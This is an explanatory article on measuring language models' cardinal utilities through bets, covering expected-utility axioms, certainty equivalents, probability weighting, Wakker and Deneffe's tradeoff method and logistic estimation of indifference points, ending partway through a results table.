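# Measuring cardinal utilities of language-model agents with bets and lotteries

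## What a cardinal utility is and why bets can measure it

A utility is a number that represents how desirable an outcome is to an agent, such as a person or a language model. Ordinal utilities give only the order of preference: the better outcome gets the higher number, but the sizes of the gaps between the numbers have no meaning. With cardinal utilities, the gaps are meaningful too, so we can compare the step from the worst of three outcomes to the middle one with the step from the middle one to the best. Economists and psychologists have long measured people's cardinal utilities by offering them bets, and researchers now offer the same kinds of bets to large language models.

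A practical reason for doing so is that an AI system acting for a user serves that user badly if it takes more or less risk than the user's goals call for, as *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) points out. Measuring how the system chooses between a sure result and a gamble is one way to check for this before trusting it with anything important.

### From a ranking to a scale

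The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) introduces the distinction with three holidays. A traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. The numbers 2, 1 and 0 represent this ranking, but so do 100, 99 and 0, or 100, 1 and 0. The ranking doesn't show whether the traveller likes Bangkok nearly as much as Cardiff or barely more than Amsterdam.

Ordinal utilities also can't be used to compare gambles. An even chance between outcomes with utilities 2 and 4 averages 3, and an even chance between two other outcomes with utilities 0 and 5 averages 2.5. Raising the 5 to 10 keeps all four outcomes in the same order but raises the second average to 5, so the second gamble now has the higher average.

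Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, found a way to measure the distances. Suppose the traveller can choose between Bangkok for certain and a lottery that gives Cardiff with probability p and Amsterdam otherwise. She takes the lottery when p is close to 1 and Bangkok when p is close to 0, and at some point in between she is indifferent. If that point is p = 3/4, Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. If it were p = 1/20, Bangkok would be only slightly better than Amsterdam, since a small chance of Cardiff would be enough to match it.

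If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff has a utility of 1, then Bangkok has a utility of 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 0.75. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, the same answer puts Bangkok at 4. Each new number is four times the old one plus one. In general, two cardinal utility functions u and u′ represent the same preferences when u′ = a·u + b, with a positive. Mathematicians call this a positive affine transformation (many texts say "linear"), and the conversion between Celsius and Fahrenheit is an example.

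Ratios of utilities therefore have no meaning. Bangkok's utility is 75% of Cardiff's on the first scale and 80% on the second. Ratios of differences are the same on both scales, and so are meaningful, because subtraction removes b and division removes a. The step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff on either scale (0.75 against 0.25, or 3 against 1).

Because the zero and unit are arbitrary, utilities also can't be compared between agents. Two travellers may both swap at 3/4 even though one badly wants to go to Cardiff and the other only dislikes it less than the alternatives. Likewise, two language models with identical measured utilities could differ in how much they care about every outcome.

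### The axioms

The Bangkok calculation took for granted that the traveller values a lottery at the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes. For a lottery L with outcomes x₁, x₂, … and probabilities p₁, p₂, …, this average is the expected utility:

EU(L) = p₁·u(x₁) + p₂·u(x₂) + …

Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out which preferences fit this formula. They start from four conditions, or axioms:

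- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in preference, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, then putting B in A's place inside a larger lottery, with everything else unchanged, never makes that lottery worse.

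They proved that an agent's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a function u such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected value of u. This u is unique up to a positive affine transformation. Stefánsson's *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk* lists a fifth axiom, which other presentations build into the set-up. Under this axiom, a lottery whose prizes are further lotteries is exactly as good as the simple lottery with the same final probabilities.

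Continuity guarantees that an indifference point exists. Independence lets an experimenter apply a utility measured with one lottery to other lotteries. It is also the axiom that people most famously break. In a version of the paradox that Maurice Allais described in 1953, many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. If we set the utility of $0 to zero, the first preference requires 0.34·u(2,400) to be larger than 0.33·u(2,500) and the second requires it to be smaller, so no utility function can fit both.

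An agent like this still has an indifference point for every bet, but its measured utilities depend on which bets the experimenter chose. Whether language models satisfy the axioms is an empirical question, though completeness is trivially satisfied when the prompt allows only the answers "A" and "B". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about economists who equate preference with choice. On their view, an agent that must choose something can never fail to have a preference.

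### Certainty equivalents and risk premiums

When the outcomes are amounts of money, it is usually easier to fix the probabilities and vary the sure amount. For example, a lottery that pays $0 or $100 with equal probability has an expected value (the probability-weighted average of its payoffs) of $50. If an agent takes the lottery when the sure amount is $39 or less, takes the sure amount when it is $41 or more, and is indifferent at $40, then $40 is the lottery's certainty equivalent, the sure amount that the agent finds exactly as good.

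The risk premium is the expected value minus the certainty equivalent, here $10. It is positive for a risk-averse agent, zero for a risk-neutral agent, and negative for a risk-seeking agent. Sign conventions differ, so the sign needs checking in every publication. In their tests of different stakes, Mikaelson and colleagues subtract the expected value from the certainty equivalent and divide by the expected value, so negative numbers mean risk aversion and the same agent would score −20%.

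If the agent maximises expected utility, the answer also gives a point on its utility curve. With u($0) = 0 and u($100) = 1, the lottery has an expected utility of 0.5, so u($40) = 0.5. The first $40 adds as much utility as the next $60. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility, and the curve is concave, so it rises less steeply as the amount grows.

### Curved utility or dislike of risk

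The agent might also be indifferent at $40 because it values every dollar equally but dislikes gambling. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, a risk-avoidant agent gives more weight to the worst outcome than to the best, even when the two are equally likely. An agent with a straight utility line is indifferent at $40 if it gives the $100 a weight of 0.4 instead of 0.5. We can't tell from this one answer whether the agent has a curved utility line or gives the $100 less weight.

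Further bets can distinguish a curved utility function from a dislike of risk, but it takes more than one or two. Suppose the agent that dislikes risk puts a weight of 0.4 on the better outcome in every even-odds lottery. It then gives a certainty equivalent of $16 for a lottery on $0 or $40, and of $64 for a lottery on $40 or $100. A curved utility function with u($16) = 0.25 and u($64) = 0.75 can reproduce both answers. For a lottery on $16 or $64, however, an agent with that function must answer $40 again, while the agent that dislikes risk answers $35.20.

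Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that curvature poorly explains people's caution over small sums. Stefánsson reports one of Rabin's results: someone who maximises expected utility and turns down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $105, however rich she is, must also turn down an even chance of losing $2,000 or winning any amount. Hardly anyone is that cautious, so if people really do refuse the small bet, something other than the declining value of money probably explains why.

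Economists have often replied that the difference does not matter, because the theory is meant to describe and predict choices, and a concave function does that whatever the reason for its shape. Ken Binmore instead defends the theory by arguing that we can use a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility to learn about choices without risk only because it leaves out any thrill or dread of gambling. Stefánsson argues from this that either the theory cannot describe attitudes to risk as such, or its utilities have little bearing on choices between sure things. Stefánsson and Bradley observe that theories with a separate function for risk can distinguish the two attitudes.

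How much this matters for a language model depends on what the measurement is for. A curve that mixes the two attitudes can be used to forecast which gambles a model will accept, provided the gambles resemble the ones in the test, but not to work out how much more the model values one outcome than another. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try to separate the two attitudes, so their certainty equivalents describe risk behaviour and are not yet utilities.

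### A language model as the subject

Language models differ from human subjects in ways that affect every measurement. A model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each position it computes a score for every possible token and turns the scores into probabilities, and the software then draws one token at random. This draw is called sampling. The temperature T is a setting that controls how random it is. If only the answers A and B are in play, with scores s(A) and s(B), then

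P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B)) / T)).

When A's score is higher by 1, the model answers A about 73% of the time at temperature 1 and about 88% at temperature 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, that share approaches 100%. So a model can give different answers to the same question, and how often it does depends partly on the temperature the experimenter picks. A model that writes out its reasoning first also samples every token of that reasoning, so two runs may reach the final choice by different routes. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) therefore record a preference as a probability in *Utility Engineering*. They ask for each comparison repeatedly, swap the order of the two options, and count the answers.

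A model also keeps no memory between calls unless the experimenter supplies earlier text. This is convenient because the experimenter can ask the same question fifty times without boredom or earlier answers affecting the results. But it also means that the model cannot keep its answers consistent by recalling earlier ones, as a person in a laboratory might. If the experimenter puts all the questions into one prompt, the model can see the whole series, but that is a somewhat different experiment.

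It is also unclear whose preferences the answers express. Mikaelson and colleagues offered models an even-odds gamble worth ten game tokens on average (play money, not text tokens) and varied who would receive the winnings. Claude Opus 5, a model from Anthropic, had a certainty equivalent of 9.10 when it chose for itself, 7.98 when it chose for a human and 9.48 when it chose for another AI. For Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, the corresponding figures were 9.60, 7.76 and 9.18. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a certainty equivalent of 9.50 in all three cases, which counts as risk-neutral on the study's ladder of sure amounts. If a prompt doesn't specify who receives the winnings, the model may assume a recipient, and different models may assume different ones.

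Personas add to the difficulty. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) fitted the function u(x) = x^ρ to the choices of a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B. An exponent ρ of 1 gives a straight line, and a lower one gives diminishing marginal utility. Without special instructions, the exponent was close to 1. When the model was prompted to act out fear, the exponent fell below 1 and the model almost stopped gambling. Such an experiment measures a model together with its prompt, so a utility published without the prompt is hard to interpret.

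### What "stable" has to mean

Numbers fitted to a model's answers measure its utilities only if they are stable. Repeating the questions, using another method, changing the stakes or rewording the prompt should give the same utilities, apart from the choice of zero and unit. Tak and colleagues similarly define a coherent preference as a stable ordering that does not depend on framing or on how it is elicited. Mikaelson and colleagues use "stable" more narrowly, for behaviour that survives repetition and minor changes to the task, and call a model "consistent" if its behaviour also survives larger changes, such as higher stakes.

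Stability under repetition means that the indifference point should stay the same, even if individual answers vary. Near that point, a model may well choose each option half the time. Agreement between methods is a stricter requirement, because two methods can each be repeatable and still give different results.

An agent with a stable utility function can have a percentage risk premium that varies with the stakes. It might give up 5% of the expected value on small lotteries and 20% on large ones, and a single curve could account for both. The utility function would be unstable if the small and large lotteries implied different curves over the amounts they share.

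The experimenter has to decide which changes in wording ought to make no difference. "A 50% chance" and "5 times in 10" describe the same lottery. A hundred dollars for the user and a hundred dollars for the model are different outcomes, and an agent may value them differently without being incoherent. The experimenter should decide this before collecting data because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns, one can explain away any violation of expected utility theory by describing the outcomes more finely after the fact.

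Even perfectly stable answers might reflect how a model solves arithmetic problems more than what it values. Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that newer models answer more consistently because they increasingly just compute the expected values and pick the option with the larger one. That calculation gives the same result however the question is phrased. If they are right, the fitted utility would be a straight line with hardly any noise.

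## Choosing a method: certainty equivalents, midpoints and tradeoffs

The quickest way to measure an agent's utility for an outcome is to ask for a numerical rating. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) asked models to rate how it would feel to win or lose sums between £0.20 and £12, from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). Such ratings may rank the outcomes correctly, but the differences between the ratings need not match the utility differences implied by the agent's choices between gambles. *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown* (Wakker and Deneffe, 1996) points out that even an agent that follows expected utility theory perfectly could report any increasing function of its utilities, such as their squares.

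Bets avoid this problem. In all the methods below, the experimenter changes one number in a choice until the agent is indifferent between the options, then writes that indifference as an equation between utilities. The methods differ mainly in how much they rely on the agent treating a stated 50% as 50%. We write (X, p; r) for a lottery that gives X with probability p and r otherwise.

The experimenter can ask for the indifference point directly or infer it from a series of choices. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) calls these valuation tasks and choice tasks, and reviews evidence that people's answers to the two can look inconsistent. *A tractable method to measure utility and loss aversion under prospect theory* (Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and L'Haridon, 2008) used choices because earlier studies had found fewer inconsistencies with them than with direct questions.

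### Probability equivalents

The traveller who weighed Bangkok against a chance of Cardiff was giving a probability equivalent. Health researchers call the same procedure a standard gamble. It has three steps:

1. Pick the best and the worst outcome and give them utilities of 1 and 0.
2. Offer some outcome x in between for certain, against the lottery (best, p; worst).
3. Change p until the agent is indifferent. That p is the utility of x.

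Each additional outcome requires one more indifference point, and no question depends on an earlier answer. Only the probability has to vary smoothly, so the outcomes don't have to be quantities.

If the worst outcome is terrible, the agent may be indifferent only when the risk of it is tiny, and testing p in equal steps will miss the indifference point. *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025) offered people gambles with death as the worst outcome, at risks from one half down to one in a million. It placed each person's indifference point midway, on a logarithmic scale, between the highest risk they accepted and the lowest they refused.

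Some decisions contain a probability equivalent without looking like a gamble. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) offered models contracts for tasks that they might fail. The lowest chance of success at which a model accepts a contract shows how it values the profit against the loss, and the paper computed a utility function for wealth from these decisions. It used the model's own estimate of its chance of success, so the utility function will be wrong if the model doesn't act on the estimate it reports.

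The experimenter can also choose each question based on the answers so far. *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation* (Chen, Liu and Xu, 2026) tracks all the utility curves that fit the earlier answers, finds the sure amount where the highest and lowest of these curves are furthest apart, and sets p halfway between them. Suppose we know only that the curve on $0–100 is concave and nowhere more than four times as steep as the straight line between its endpoints. The utility of $25 could then be anything from 0.25 to 1, which is the widest gap on the curve. The first question is therefore a choice between $25 for sure and a 62.5% chance of $100, and either answer halves the gap at $25.

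### Probability weighting

All of these calculations take p at face value, and people often don't. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe how people actually choose, replaces each probability p with a decision weight w(p). One common formula, which *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) applies to language models' choices, is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

With γ = 1 the weight equals the probability. With γ = 0.61, which Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992 for people choosing among gains, a 50% chance gets a weight of 0.42 and a 3% chance gets a weight of 0.10.

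Suppose an agent has these weights and its true utility for $x between $0 and $100 is √x/10, so $100 has a utility of 1 and $25 has a utility of 0.5. The agent is indifferent between $25 and a chance p of $100 when w(p) = 0.5. This happens when p is about 0.65, so the experimenter records a utility of 0.65 for $25. For $1, which has a true utility of 0.1, the experimenter records only 0.03. The method uses a different point on the weighting function for each outcome, so the errors vary in size and direction.

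### Certainty equivalents and chained midpoints

The experimenter finds a certainty equivalent by keeping the lottery fixed and changing the sure amount. The certainty equivalent of (100, p; 0) has utility p, so lotteries with different probabilities give different points on the curve. These points have the same weakness as probability equivalents, because each one depends on how the agent weights a different probability.

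Many experimenters therefore use only even odds and build the curve by repeated halving:

1. Find the sure amount that is exactly as good as (100, ½; 0). It is the utility midpoint of $0 and $100, with a utility of 0.5. Call it m.
2. Find the sure amount that is as good as (m, ½; 0). Its utility is 0.25.
3. Find the sure amount that is as good as (100, ½; m). Its utility is 0.75.
4. If the curve needs more detail, split each of the four intervals in the same way.

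Three indifference points divide the scale into quarters, and seven divide it into eighths. Echenique and Prasad (2019), in *Incentive Compatible Active Learning*, note that a binary search finds each point quickly. Locating an amount between $0 and $100 to within a dollar takes seven questions, whereas a list in one-dollar steps needs 99. Echenique and Prasad also warn that a subject who understands the search can answer falsely to get better offers later, which matters only if the answers have consequences. With a language model, noise is the more immediate problem, because one stray answer sends the search into the wrong half of the range.

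The following table shows what the first three steps return for three agents.

| Agent | Recorded as 0.25 | Recorded as 0.5 | Recorded as 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility √x, weight 0.5 on even odds | $6.25 | $25 | $56.25 |
| Utility √x, weight 0.42 on the better prize | $3.11 | $17.64 | $44.04 |
| Averages the dollar amounts | $25 | $50 | $75 |

The first agent's answers are correct, since √6.25, √25 and √56.25 are 2.5, 5 and 7.5. The second agent has the same utility function, but it gives the better prize of every even-odds lottery a weight of 0.42. It values the first lottery at 0.42 × 10 = 4.2, so its answer is 4.2² = 17.64. All three of its answers are too low, so the curve through them is too concave. Fitting the power function x^ρ gives an exponent of 0.40 from the two lower points and 0.35 from the upper one, when the true exponent is 0.5.

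Part of the error in the second and third answers comes from the first. The experimenter records a utility of 0.5 for $17.64, but its true utility is 0.42, so the error is 0.08. The next lottery pays $17.64 or nothing. If its prize had been $25, the true midpoint, the agent would have answered $4.41, with a true utility of 0.21 and an error of 0.04. Instead the agent answers $3.11, with a true utility of 0.176 and an error of 0.074. The extra 0.034 is 42% of the first error. In the upper half, 58% of the first error carries over, and the answer of $44.04 has a true utility of 0.664 instead of 0.75.

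Random errors carry over in the same way. If each answer has an independent error of the same size in utility, the errors at the two quarter points are about 1.1 times as large as the error at the midpoint. The increase is small, but a single chain doesn't reveal it. *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* criticizes chained standard gambles for giving one estimate for each item and no measure of its error. With a language model, an experimenter can measure the error by running the whole chain many times from the beginning.

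### Separate certainty equivalents with a fitted weight

Abdellaoui and colleagues found a way to keep the simple questions and drop the chain. They choose one probability and use it in every lottery, but vary the two prizes. Only one decision weight then matters, and they estimate it together with the utility function. If utility is x^α and the weight is δ, the certainty equivalent G of a lottery that pays x or a smaller prize y is

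G = (δ·(x^α − y^α) + y^α)^(1/α).

The experimenter finds G for several pairs of prizes and picks the α and δ that fit best. The questions are independent, so an error in one does not spread to the rest. However, the method assumes a shape for the curve, here a power function. Abdellaoui and colleagues tried it on 48 graduate students and needed 10 to 12 indifference points from each to cover both gains and losses. The fitted utility did not depend on which probability the researchers used, as expected if the weight has absorbed the distortion.

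The choice of prizes matters because when y is zero, G is δ^(1/α) times x, so the certainty equivalent is the same fraction of the prize at every stake. The √x agent with a weight of 0.42 always answers 17.64% of the prize. An agent with an exponent of about 0.40 and no weighting gives the same answer, so such lotteries cannot distinguish the two, however many are used. A lottery on $25 or $100 can, because the √x agent answers $50.41 and the other agent answers about $55.

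All this treats the weights as a fixed property of the agent, which *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) disputes. Its model attributes apparent weighting to the difficulty of comparing a lottery with a series of sure amounts. When people state certainty equivalents, they seem to overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. The model predicts the reverse for probability equivalents, and the paper cites human experiments that found such inconsistencies. If the model is right, using weights estimated from certainty equivalents to correct probability equivalents will make the errors worse.

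### Ramsey's even-odds event

Ramsey's method needs no stated probabilities. The experimenter first looks for an event E that the agent treats as even odds. Let a be a better prize than b. The agent chooses between a lottery that pays a if E happens and b if it doesn't, and a lottery that pays b if E happens and a if it doesn't. If the agent is indifferent and gives E a probability of π, then

π·u(a) + (1 − π)·u(b) = π·u(b) + (1 − π)·u(a),

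which is possible only if π = ½. The agent must not care about E for its own sake, so a coin toss is suitable but the agent's own success at a task may not be.

The experimenter can then have the agent compare pairs of lotteries on E. If the agent is indifferent between (X if E, x if not) and (Y if E, y if not), then u(X) + u(x) = u(Y) + u(y). Rearranging gives u(X) − u(Y) = u(y) − u(x), so the step in utility from Y to X is as large as the step from x to y. Donald Davidson, Patrick Suppes and Sidney Siegel used this idea in the 1950s to find six equally spaced outcomes for each of their subjects. According to Wakker and Deneffe, only one choice per subject involved a sure outcome.

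Ramsey's test doesn't detect the weighting in the √x example. An agent that gives weight 0.42 to the better prize and 0.58 to the worse one, whichever way the event falls, values both lotteries in the test equally, so E passes. With four prizes X > Y > y > x, the agent is indifferent between a lottery over X and x and a lottery over Y and y when 0.42·(u(X) − u(Y)) = 0.58·(u(y) − u(x)). The experimenter then records the two utility differences as equal, although u(X) − u(Y) is 1.38 times u(y) − u(x). The test is still worth running on a language model, since it can reveal a preference for heads over tails.

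### The tradeoff method

Wakker and Deneffe's tradeoff method makes the weight cancel out, whatever it is. The steps are:

1. Choose a probability p, a starting amount x₀ and two reference amounts, r and a larger one, R.
2. Find the x₁ that makes (x₁, p; r) as good as (x₀, p; R).
3. Put x₁ in the place of x₀, and find the x₂ that makes (x₂, p; r) as good as (x₁, p; R).
4. Continue until the amounts cover the range of interest.

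In every question the agent loses the difference between R and r on one branch, and the experimenter looks for the gain on the other branch that makes up for it. Let π be the weight the agent gives to the branch that pays the x amounts, and 1 − π the weight on the other branch. The first indifference means

π·u(x₁) + (1 − π)·u(r) = π·u(x₀) + (1 − π)·u(R),

which rearranges to

π·(u(x₁) − u(x₀)) = (1 − π)·(u(R) − u(r)).

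The second indifference gives, in the same way,

π·(u(x₂) − u(x₁)) = (1 − π)·(u(R) − u(r)).

The right-hand sides are identical, so the left-hand sides are equal. Dividing by π gives u(x₂) − u(x₁) = u(x₁) − u(x₀), so x₁ is the utility midpoint of x₀ and x₂. The experimenter doesn't need to know π, as long as it is above zero and the same in both questions.

To keep π the same, r and R must both lie below all the x amounts or both lie above them. In modern versions of prospect theory, a branch's weight depends on whether it pays the better or the worse prize. If an x amount crosses r or R partway through, the weight changes and no longer cancels. The amounts should also be all gains or all losses, because gains and losses have separate weights.

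When p = ½, the √x agent puts a weight of 0.42 on the better prize. If x₀ = $0, r = $115 and R = $201, the x amounts are always the worse prize, so their weight is 0.58. Each step then raises √x by 0.42 × (√201 − √115) / 0.58, or 2.5. The agent's answers are about $6.25, $25, $56 and $100, which match the true quarters of the scale. Without any weighting, the agent would answer about $12, $48 and $107, which are also equally spaced in utility.

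Badly chosen reference amounts can produce the wrong midpoint. If r = $10 and R = $50, the same agent answers $8.01 and then $43.73, because the second answer has moved above r. The experimenter would conclude that $8.01 is the midpoint of $0 and $43.73, but the true midpoint is $10.93.

Wakker and Deneffe compared the tradeoff method with chained midpoints and probability equivalents in an experiment on length of life. The 41 students and medical residents in the analysis imagined choosing between two operations whose outcomes depended on which disease they had. Starting from 6 years, the tradeoff questions gave points equally spaced in utility at 11.3, 17.0, 23.1 and 31.5 years on average. Chained midpoints over the same range were lower, at 10.1, 15.2 and 21.4 years, implying a more concave utility curve. Twenty people also gave probability equivalents for their own three middle points.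 These averaged 0.54, 0.70 and 0.88, where expected utility theory requires 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. In a second experiment, with money, the midpoints were close to the tradeoff answers, but the probability equivalents were again too high.

Probability weighting would produce this pattern, but the questions always came in the same order. The tradeoff questions came first because the later questions used their answers, so practice or fatigue may account for some of the difference. With a language model, an experimenter can rule this out by asking each question in a separate call.

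With the tradeoff method, the agent has to compare two lotteries instead of a lottery and a sure amount, and the experimenter needs one more indifference point than with the other methods to get the same number of utilities. The experimenter can choose where the sequence of amounts starts but not where it ends. Errors also add up along the sequence. Wakker and Deneffe estimate that if the errors are independent and equally large, the ninth amount is three times as uncertain as the first. The method removes the systematic error from probability weighting, but it passes on more random error than repeated halving does.

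### Agents that only average the numbers

The last agent in the table computes each lottery's expected value and names that amount. Its midpoints of $50, $25 and $75 lie on a straight line, as does its probability equivalent of 0.25 for $25. In the tradeoff method with even odds, each answer exceeds the previous one by exactly R − r, which again gives a straight line. An agent that truly values every dollar equally would give the same answers, so none of the five procedures can distinguish the two.

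Some people take this shortcut too. In Wakker and Deneffe's experiments, 20 of 81 subjects answered the certainty-equivalent questions with expected values, and 16 kept the differences constant in the tradeoff questions.

Language models may normally calculate a lottery's expected value, even when they choose against it. Mikaelson and colleagues had two other models code the written reasoning behind choices that went against the expected value. Every model except GPT-5.6, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 had stated an expected value in at least 93% of those cases. In the study's test of financial stakes, the prompt itself gives the lottery's expected value, so the model only has to compare two numbers. An experimenter who wants to measure utility should leave the expected value out of the prompt.

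The tradeoff method also works with events that have no stated probability, such as a rise in the stock market, as long as the agent gives the event the same weight throughout. Leaving out the probability makes the expected value harder to compute, but a model can still assume a probability or add the same amount each time. Changing the outcomes is a better way to test whether a model is only doing arithmetic. Mikaelson and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro went by the stated quantities of every good and did not adjust for extra units being worth less. If a model's answers imply linear utility even for goods whose extra units are clearly worth less, the answers are more likely to reflect arithmetic than utility.

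### What researchers have tried on language models

No published study seems to have run the tradeoff method, or a full chain of midpoints, on a language model. Most existing results come from separate certainty equivalents and from formulas fitted to choices. *LLM economicus?* (2024) collected certainty equivalents in 56 game settings and fitted a value function and a weighting function. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo showed no distortion of probabilities for gains, but GPT-4 Turbo distorted them more than people do for losses. Tak and colleagues combined their power function with a different weighting formula, developed by Drazen Prelec. These results depend on the chosen formulas, and the GPT-4 models are now several generations old.

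Mikaelson and colleagues report where the certainty equivalent lies between the two prizes, on a scale from 0 at the lower prize to 1 at the higher. They write this position as u, although it is not a utility. They did not fit a utility function, and they argue that earlier work, including *LLM economicus?* and *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025), does not support a single stable one across models.

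Their data could still reveal a good deal about weighting. One of their tests uses sixteen numerical gambles at even odds, with four expected values and four spreads between the prizes, which is almost the design of Abdellaoui and colleagues. An agent with a linear utility function and a weight of 0.42 would have a position of 0.42 in all sixteen gambles, whereas the position of an agent with a smoothly curved utility function and no weighting would move towards 0.5 as the two prizes came closer together.

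The newest Sonnet, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models in the study stay close to 0.5 throughout. They therefore show no curvature or weighting at even odds, and every method should produce nearly the same straight line for them. The choice of method matters for more cautious models, such as Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.2.

### Which method to use

For predicting which gambles a model will accept, plain certainty equivalents are enough. The experimenter can report them in money and never mention utility.

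Separate certainty equivalents at a single probability are the best default for measuring the shape of a utility function over money. Several of the lotteries need a lower prize well above zero, for the reason given earlier. In their stability tests, Mikaelson and colleagues asked about each of eleven sure amounts fifty times, or 550 calls for one indifference point. Twelve lotteries would take 6,600 calls at that rate, but the calls can all run at the same time.

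The tradeoff method is worth the extra work when a claim depends on the curvature being real, such as the claim that a model values a user's first $1,000 more than the second. It assumes no formula for the utility function or the probability weights. Four steps take 2,200 calls under the same scheme, and the experimenter has to finish each step before writing the next question. Wakker and Deneffe suggest checking the sequence with a different pair of reference amounts, which should again give equal steps.

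When outcomes don't come in amounts, probability equivalents are almost the only option. Utilities near 0 or 1 are the most suspect, because people distort extreme probabilities most. Ramsey's method is useful when the experimenter can't or doesn't want to state a probability, but it also needs a check for probability weighting.

Chained midpoints are hard to recommend as a first measurement. They need about as many questions as separate certainty equivalents, and an error in one midpoint carries into the later ones. They make sense once the experimenter has established with other lotteries that the model gives even odds a weight close to 0.5, because they then trace the utility curve without assuming a formula for it. If the first few certainty equivalents equal the expected values, a more elaborate method will not help, and the experimenter should change the outcomes instead.

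## Putting the bets to a model and estimating indifference

When a model can only answer A or B, the experimenter has to estimate its indifference point from many answers. Mikaelson and colleagues, writing for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, offer a choice between a lottery that pays 20 or 0 game tokens with equal probability and a sure amount from 5 to 15 tokens. They ask about each sure amount 50 times.

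### The price list

Economists call such a series of choices a price list. As the sure amounts rise, an agent should switch once from the gamble to the sure amount. Some experimenters show people the whole list and ask where they would switch. Mikaelson and colleagues instead put each choice to the model in a separate call and give no hint that there are others.

Showing a model the whole list of choices can influence its answer. The middle of a list from 5 to 15 is 10, which is also the lottery's expected value, so a model could pick the risk-neutral switching point without considering the lottery. Claude Opus 5's certainty equivalent differed by 1.46 tokens between seeing the whole list and getting the choices in separate calls.

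The prompt introduces a choice game and instructs the model to assess internally which option is better for it, then choose one. The two options follow, and the model replies with a letter. The temperature is 1. The sure amount comes first in half of the calls and second in the rest, because models can favour a position. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found that moving an option within a menu can change how strongly a model favours it. This rarely overturns a clear preference, but it can decide a close choice, and the choices around the certainty equivalent are all close.

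### Fitting the choice curve

The following invented counts show how often a somewhat cautious model might take the sure amount. The fitted curve's predicted counts are below them.

| Sure amount (tokens) | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure amount chosen, out of 50 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 15 | 30 | 41 | 47 | 49 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Fitted curve | 0.5 | 1.7 | 5.5 | 14.9 | 29.6 | 41.7 | 47.2 | 49.2 | 49.8 | 49.9 | 50.0 |

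The curve is a logistic function of the sure amount x:

P(sure) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₀ + β₁·x))).

β₁ sets how steeply the curve rises. At the certainty equivalent (CE) the model chooses each option half the time, which requires β₀ + β₁·x = 0, so

CE = −β₀ / β₁.

The best fit has β₀ = −10.724 and β₁ = 1.233, so the certainty equivalent is 10.724 / 1.233, or 8.70 tokens. This matches the table, where the count passes 25 between 8 and 9 tokens. The risk premium is 1.30 tokens, or 13% of the expected value.

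The logistic shape is partly justified for language models because the sampling rule for one-letter answers is itself logistic. Buchanan and Foster show that this rule is exactly a random utility model, with the scores as utilities and the temperature as the size of the noise. If each extra token of the sure amount raises the difference between the two letters' scores by a constant, the choice curve is logistic too. Doubling the temperature would then halve β₁ and leave the certainty equivalent unchanged. This no longer holds exactly when the model reasons before answering, because the temperature also affects the reasoning.

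To see how precise the estimate is, Mikaelson and colleagues use a likelihood interval. They force the curve to cross 50% at some candidate value c, refit the slope, and check how much less probable the observed answers become. The interval contains every c for which

2·(ℓ_max − ℓ(c)) ≤ 3.84,

where ℓ_max is the log-likelihood of the best curve and ℓ(c) that of the best curve crossing at c. The threshold of 3.84 gives 95% confidence. In the invented data, forcing the curve to cross at 9 tokens makes the left side about 5.6, so 9 is excluded. The interval runs from 8.44 to 8.95.

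For comparisons between lotteries, they use the position u mentioned earlier. With a lower prize L and a higher prize H, it is

u = (CE − L) / (H − L).

Here u = 8.70 / 20 = 0.435, where 0.5 is risk-neutral. This position is more suitable than a percentage risk premium because it runs from 0 to 1 for either kind of lottery, while the premium's possible range depends on the payoffs. An agent can give up at most 15% of the expected value on a lottery over $85 or $115, but up to 100% on a lottery over $0 or $200.

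The study's appendix first defines L and H as the ends of the list of sure amounts. Using these ends instead of the prizes makes no difference when the list runs from one prize to the other. But on the list from 5 to 15, the same certainty equivalent would have a position of 0.37, so anyone who reports a position should say which ends they used.

### Why a risk-neutral model scores 9.5

Mikaelson and colleagues tested nine models in most of their experiments. The table gives the results for the 20-or-0 lottery when each model chose for itself and the tokens had no stated use.

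| Model | Developer | Certainty equivalent | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 9.10 | 8.96–9.20 |
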